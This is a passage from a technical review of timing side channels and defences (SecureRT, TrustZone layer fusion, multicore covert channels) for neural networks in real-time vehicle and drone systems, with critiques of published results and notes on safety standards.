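| Controller | Period | Longest delay that meets all deadlines | Longest delay that also controls well |
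|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 10 ms | 8 ms | 3 ms |
| Trajectory tracking | 20 ms | 13 ms | 8 ms |
| Electronic stability | 40 ms | 35 ms | 12 ms |

A scheduler that checked only deadlines could therefore delay the stability controller almost three times as long as it should.

Their defence, SecureRT, stays within the stricter limits. It searches in advance for a sequence of delays that minimises how long untrusted tasks can run while a fresh command is open to tampering. For the trajectory controller, the delays were 8, 0, 5, 0, 5, 8, 5, 0, 5 and 0 ms, repeated every 200 ms. In the design calculation, these delays cut the time open to tampering by 60%, from 45 to 18 ms per cycle.

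Sain and colleagues then attacked the controller on a Raspberry Pi 4 for about three seconds. With SecureRT, the controlled system stayed close to its planned path and its control cost settled near the normal value. With random Laplace delays, some of the false commands got through and the control cost kept rising. The test conditions favoured SecureRT, because the random delays could reach 13 ms, the longest the deadlines allowed, while SecureRT's delays were capped at 8 ms and its controller was designed to expect them.

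The paper presents the method as a defence against timing inference, but its results concern tampering. SecureRT uses its delays only after a detector detects abnormal vehicle behaviour, and an observer that only measures its own timing would never trigger the detector. Even with the delays on, an attacker could fold a recording at a period of 200 ms instead of 20 ms and find the same ten gaps in every cycle. Sain and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

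### When a late answer is worse than a leak

Running a perception network at random intervals can make its outputs older when they arrive and cause the programs that use them to misjudge motion. Suppose a tracker is set for images 50 ms apart, but the next one comes after 75 ms. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second will have moved 11.25 cm, and the tracker will calculate a speed of 2.25 metres a second. Software that records when each image was taken avoids this error, but it still has to wait for the image.

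For a network that triggers emergency braking, a late result is clearly worse than the leak. In the example with ε at 10, the gap between two images could reach 150 ms instead of the usual 50 ms. An obstacle that appears just after one image might then go unseen for an extra 100 ms, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 2 metres. The noise briefly hides whether the car is in town, but anyone who can see the car already knows that.

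The trade-off between delay and leakage is different for a surveillance drone that photographs secret locations. If its images are used for mapping rather than steering, a delay of 100 ms does little harm, while a leak could reveal what its operator is looking for. A designer could add random variation to the camera task's timing and leave the flight controller's timing unchanged.

Some leaks are dangerous because they help an attacker seize control, as with the rover in ScheduLeak. Even there, adding timing noise is a poor first defence, because authenticating the motor commands would stop the takeover without making the steering irregular.

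The published tests of the ε-Scheduler and SecureRT, and Cai and Phan's test of randomisation, used motor control, video streaming, car controllers and simulated tasks, but no neural networks. A network that waits for camera frames may be unable to start early. The scheduler could then only delay it, so its average rate would fall further than the formulas suggest.

These schedulers also control only the CPU. If the network runs on a GPU, SchedGuard can suspend the attacker's CPU program for 10 ms, but a kernel the program has already sent to the GPU can keep running and timing the network's turns.

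## Trusted enclaves and separated hardware

A scheduler can change when programs run, but the network and the attacker still share a processor. A designer can separate them further by running the network in a trusted enclave or on its own hardware. An enclave protects the network's weights even if an attacker takes over the operating system, but it does not hide how long the network runs.

### Fitting a network into an enclave

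Many drones and other embedded devices use ARM processors, whose enclave technology is TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs an ordinary operating system such as Linux, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system. When a program calls the secure world, the core stops its normal work until the call returns.

The secure world has little memory. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for it, supports 16 MB, while the neural network VGG-16 needs 528 MB to run. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) therefore splits the network by layer. It keeps each layer's weights in an encrypted file in ordinary storage. The enclave loads one file, decrypts it, computes the layer and frees the memory for the next. This works because a layer needs only its own weights and the previous layer's output. If a single layer is too large, *DeepTrustRT*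 first shrinks it with an existing method that deletes unimportant connections and makes many weights share a value. That method cut one version of the network AlexNet from 240 MB to 6.9 MB.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, Babar and Hasan measured about 20 ms for the five calls that start and end an enclave session, so a network that opens a new session for each of its eight layers spends about 160 ms on them.

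Layer fusion reduces the number of visits by sending as many layers together as the enclave can hold. In one of the paper's examples, the first six layers of a network take up 7.2 MB and the last two take up 4.2 MB, so an 8 MB enclave can run all eight in two visits. The table shows how fusion affects the times, in the paper's arbitrary units, for three networks that share a core.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Total load on the core |
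|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 700 | 1,500 | 3,000 | |
| Computation alone | 290 | 270 | 290 | 69% |
| With one visit per layer | 450 | 390 | 450 | 105% |
| With two visits each | 330 | 310 | 330 | 79% |

With one visit per layer, the core has more work than it can ever finish. With fused layers, all three networks meet their deadlines.

The scheduler can also fill leftover space in the enclave with layers from another network. In a smaller example with 15 layers, grouping each network's layers separately reduces the visits from 15 to 5, and mixing networks saves only one more.

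A fused group also holds the core for longer, because OP-TEE does not let other tasks interrupt the enclave. The paper's deadline check includes this wait, but its formula counts only the switching time, not the computation time. An urgent task that arrives just after a long group has started could therefore wait longer than the check accounts for.

### Results on three networks

Babar and Hasan measured the switching overhead on the Raspberry Pi and used it to test randomly generated task sets. Layer fusion could schedule up to three times as many of these sets as the layer-by-layer method under earliest-deadline-first scheduling. The follow-up, *Optimizing Confidential Deep Learning for Real-Time Systems*, reports up to five times as many under rate-monotonic scheduling. Both figures are best cases, and such ratios grow quickly as the number of sets the layer-by-layer method can schedule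 approaches zero. That method could schedule none once the load reached 60%.

The reduction in enclave visits depended on the network. These figures are for a processor load of 50% and 5 to 25 tasks.

| Workload | How many times fewer visits with fusion |
|---|---|
| Tiny Darknet | 11.05 to 11.12 |
| AlexNet-squeezed | 8.66 to 9.85 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 5.45 to 6.12 |
| Randomly generated networks | 1.96 to 2.03 |

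Some of the published settings are hard to reconcile with the scheduling results. The periods were 50 to 100 ms, and every randomly generated network had at least five layers. At 20 ms per layer, switching alone would take at least 100 ms, so the layer-by-layer method should have missed its deadlines at any load. The measured delays are also inconsistent with Babar and Hasan's conclusion that fusion adds less delay. For Tiny Darknet, the delay was 2.95 seconds with fusion and 1.54 seconds without it, and fusion was slower for YOLOv3-tiny too. Delays of seconds would be too long for a perception network that has to run every 50 ms.

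The researchers also ran two object-detection networks alongside ArduPilot's own tasks. Two tasks missed their deadlines with the layer-by-layer method, and none did with fusion. The paper gives the networks' period as 5 without a unit, presumably seconds, since one enclave visit takes 20 ms.

Much of the switching time may be avoidable. Opening a session took 18 of the 20 ms, while sending a command to a session that was already open took only 0.28 ms. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) estimated that splitting a network by layer on the same model of Raspberry Pi would add 33.05 ms. Decryption accounts for about 31.4 ms of that, which leaves roughly 0.08 ms for each of the 22 switches. A program that kept one session open might therefore save most of the time that fusion saves. Babar and Hasan did not compare fusion with such a program.

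### What the enclave leaves visible

The timing attacks on schedulers never read the victim's memory, so encrypting or hiding that memory does not stop them. If the 15 ms perception network moves into an enclave on the same core, a lower-priority observer is still delayed by 15 ms when both start together. Timing also leaks from Intel's enclaves, and Tian and colleagues could tell from outside an enclave which exit a network had taken.

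An enclave can make the attack easier. Under the rate-monotonic rule, the observer, which runs every 20 ms, has priority over the network, which runs every 50 ms. The observer always finishes in 2 ms, so its response times reveal nothing about the network. If the network runs in an enclave that nothing can interrupt, the observer's job at 60 ms waits until 65 ms despite its higher priority. The response times become 2, 2, 2, 7 and 2 ms, which reveals when the network's run ended.

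Aguida and Hasan detected when a TrustZone system switched modes and inferred when its critical tasks arrived. They warn that an attacker could use this to work out the pattern of execution inside the secure world. Because their paper is a four-page work in progress, it is better evidence that the leak exists than of how reliably an attacker could use it. It does not single out neural networks.

Babar and Hasan cite this attack as a limitation of their system. They assume an attacker may already know every task's period and execution time, and they leave the network's structure unencrypted because it is usually public. As a possible defence, they suggest varying which layers the scheduler fuses to make the visits less predictable, but they did not test this.

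Time in the secure world can also disturb the operating system's clock. Small real-time operating systems count time with a regular interrupt, or tick. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, studied secure services that block these interrupts while they run. The processor remembers only one missed tick, so if the ticks are $T$ apart and the service starts $\phi$ after the last one and runs for $A$, the clock loses

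$$\max\left(0,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\phi + A}{T} \right\rfloor - 1\right)$$

ticks. With a tick every 1 ms, a 15 ms visit would cost 14 ticks. In the researchers' tests on a Cortex-M33, installing a software update set the clock back by about 2.9 seconds, and checking the integrity of the ordinary software set it back by 202 to 238 ms.

Joia Neto and colleagues treat this as a timekeeping fault rather than a leak, and correct it by having the secure world add the missing ticks. But a program could calculate how long the secure world had run by comparing the faulty clock with an independent timer. Even with the clock corrected, the program could detect the interruption by measuring the full gap in its own execution. In another of their tests, frequent short security checks made the clock drift at a different rate for each of six ordinary programs, so the drift might help identify a program.

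TrustZone's two worlds also share caches. According to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), attacks such as TruSpy used cache contention to extract sensitive information from TrustZone, but researchers had barely explored what such attacks could reveal about machine learning.

### Would splitting the network reveal each layer?

Splitting a network by layer may expose more timing information than running it whole. Suppose the 15 ms network has four layers that take 7, 4, 3 and 1 ms. Running them all in a single enclave visit reveals only the total, while a separate visit for each layer could reveal all four durations. An attacker could compare these durations with recordings of known networks, which should identify a design much more reliably than comparing total times. If the scheduler fused the layers in pairs, the attacker would see only 11 and 4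 ms.

The time an individual layer takes can also depend on the input, as Shukla and colleagues found for max pooling. They timed the layers from inside the victim's program, but an outside program could take a similar measurement if an enclave returned after every layer. Their attack needs thousands of runs, and they did not test it on an enclave.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work in practice. The attacker needs to see the boundaries between visits to the enclave, and a low-priority observer may not get the core until the whole network has finished. An observer with an earlier deadline could run between visits under Babar and Hasan's scheduler, which makes a new decision each time a task returns from the enclave. Even then, the 20 ms of switching would have to vary very little for a 1 ms layer to stand out. If the architecture is already public, its layer times reveal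 little unless they vary with the input.

An experiment could settle the question by running several networks in the enclave whole, split and fused, and measuring how often an unprivileged program identifies each one. Neither Babar and Hasan nor Shukla and colleagues did this.

### Leakage between separate cores

Giving the neural network its own core removes the delays that a shared scheduler causes. Partitioning the last-level cache blocks Prime+Probe there, but requests to that cache and to main memory still travel over a shared on-chip network.

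In *Timing Interference in Multi-Core RISC-V Systems*, Wrisley, Guanciale and colleagues measured timing interference between cores on a two-core version of OpenPiton, an open-source processor design, which they built on a programmable chip. Each core had private caches, and the two shared a second-level cache and main memory. The attacker and victim shared no data or cache lines, and the attacker could only time its own reads. A read from one part of the shared cache took about 30 clock cycles when the other core was idle and about 42 when it was busy.

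Two colluding programs could use this as a covert channel. The sender read memory heavily to send a one and stayed idle to send a zero. The researchers calculated the channel's capacity as

$$C = r\,\bigl(1 - H(p)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the number of bits sent per second, $p$ is the share that arrive wrong, and $H(p)$ is the information lost to those errors, from 0 when $p$ is 0 to 1 when $p$ is one half. The best arrangement sent 70,000 bits a second with 0.25% errors, a capacity of about 68,200. One arrangement had looked safe because the average read took 29.75 cycles with the other core idle and 29.85 with it busy, but it still carried 17,500 bits a second.

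The evidence for a side channel is weaker. After averaging 1,000 recordings, Wrisley and colleagues could tell whether the victim's second memory access had found its data in the private cache. They explain how this might help recover an encryption key, but they did not recover one, and no victim was a neural network. The system ran at only 67 MHz with no operating system and almost no noise.

A neural network would probably be easy to detect on such a chip. Contention from the other core lengthened a matrix multiplication from 471 to 482 ms but had no effect on a navigation program, which made far fewer memory requests. The requests that made the multiplication sensitive to contention would also slow a program on the other core.

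The researchers then made the two programs take turns using memory. This reduced the channel's capacity to a few bits a second, and they conclude that software cannot remove the channel completely without a large loss of performance. The test only partly supports this conclusion. At 60,000 bits a second, an error rate of 49.5% instead of 50% gives a calculated capacity of about 4 bits a second, so the remaining capacity could be due to chance. They also did not measure the performance loss, which is likely to be substantial because memory sits idle whenever a program does not use its turn. And the colluding programs were written to keep to their turns, whereas a real system would have to block an attacker's access to memory.

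### A core, an accelerator or a computer of its own

The more hardware the network has to itself, the fewer channels remain.

| What the network has to itself | What this removes | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| A processor core | Scheduling delays and contention in that core's private caches | Shared cache, on-chip network, main memory |
| An accelerator | Time slices and traces of the accelerator's recent use | Main memory, the link to the processor, time to answer |
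| A whole computer | All contention with programs outside it | Time to answer, message traffic, power use and radio emissions |

Moving a network to a separate computer does not hide running times that depend on the input, so the attack by Asher and colleagues could still work. An attacker with physical access could also measure power use. The attacks in *Leaky Nets* used both timing and power to recover networks' parameters and inputs.

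Extra hardware shortens a drone's flight. Suppose a 1.5 kg drone uses 150 W, nearly all of it to hover, and can fly for 30 minutes. A second computer with its mounting and cooling adds 150 g and draws 10 W. Hovering power is roughly proportional to weight raised to the exponent 1.5, so 10% more weight takes about 15% more power. The drone then uses about 183 W in total and can fly for less than 25 minutes.

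A car can easily carry another 150 g and supply another 10 W, so cost matters more than weight or power. If the additional computer and its wiring cost $100 per car, a manufacturer that builds 500,000 cars would pay $50 million, plus the cost of testing and maintaining a second system.

Moving the untrusted program to separate hardware is often cheaper than moving the network. A logging tool or a gimbal controller needs little computing power and could run on a microcontroller that weighs a few grams. The attacker would then lose access to the core, the caches and the GPU. A second vision program, however, would need a much more powerful processor.

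### Leakage and interference in safety standards

Engineers already study many of these shared parts because contention can make a program miss its deadline. Wrisley and colleagues treat this interference and information leakage as two effects of the same contention, but fixing one does not fix the other. For example, adding 11 ms to the matrix multiplication's time budget would let it meet its deadline, but it would still be detectable.

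ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for designers to prevent one piece of software from causing another to fail. Its examples of timing faults include blocked execution, deadlock and wrongly allocated processor time. AMC 20-193, the European guidance on multicore processors in aircraft, similarly calls for manufacturers to find the channels through which programs can delay each other and to show that the software still finishes on time. Neither document appears to limit the information one program may obtain from another's timing.

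ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, covers confidentiality. It requires manufacturers to identify threats and rate the possible damage, including to privacy, but does not prescribe particular technical solutions. A timing leak can therefore count as a threat, but testing for it depends on whether the manufacturer's own analysis includes it.
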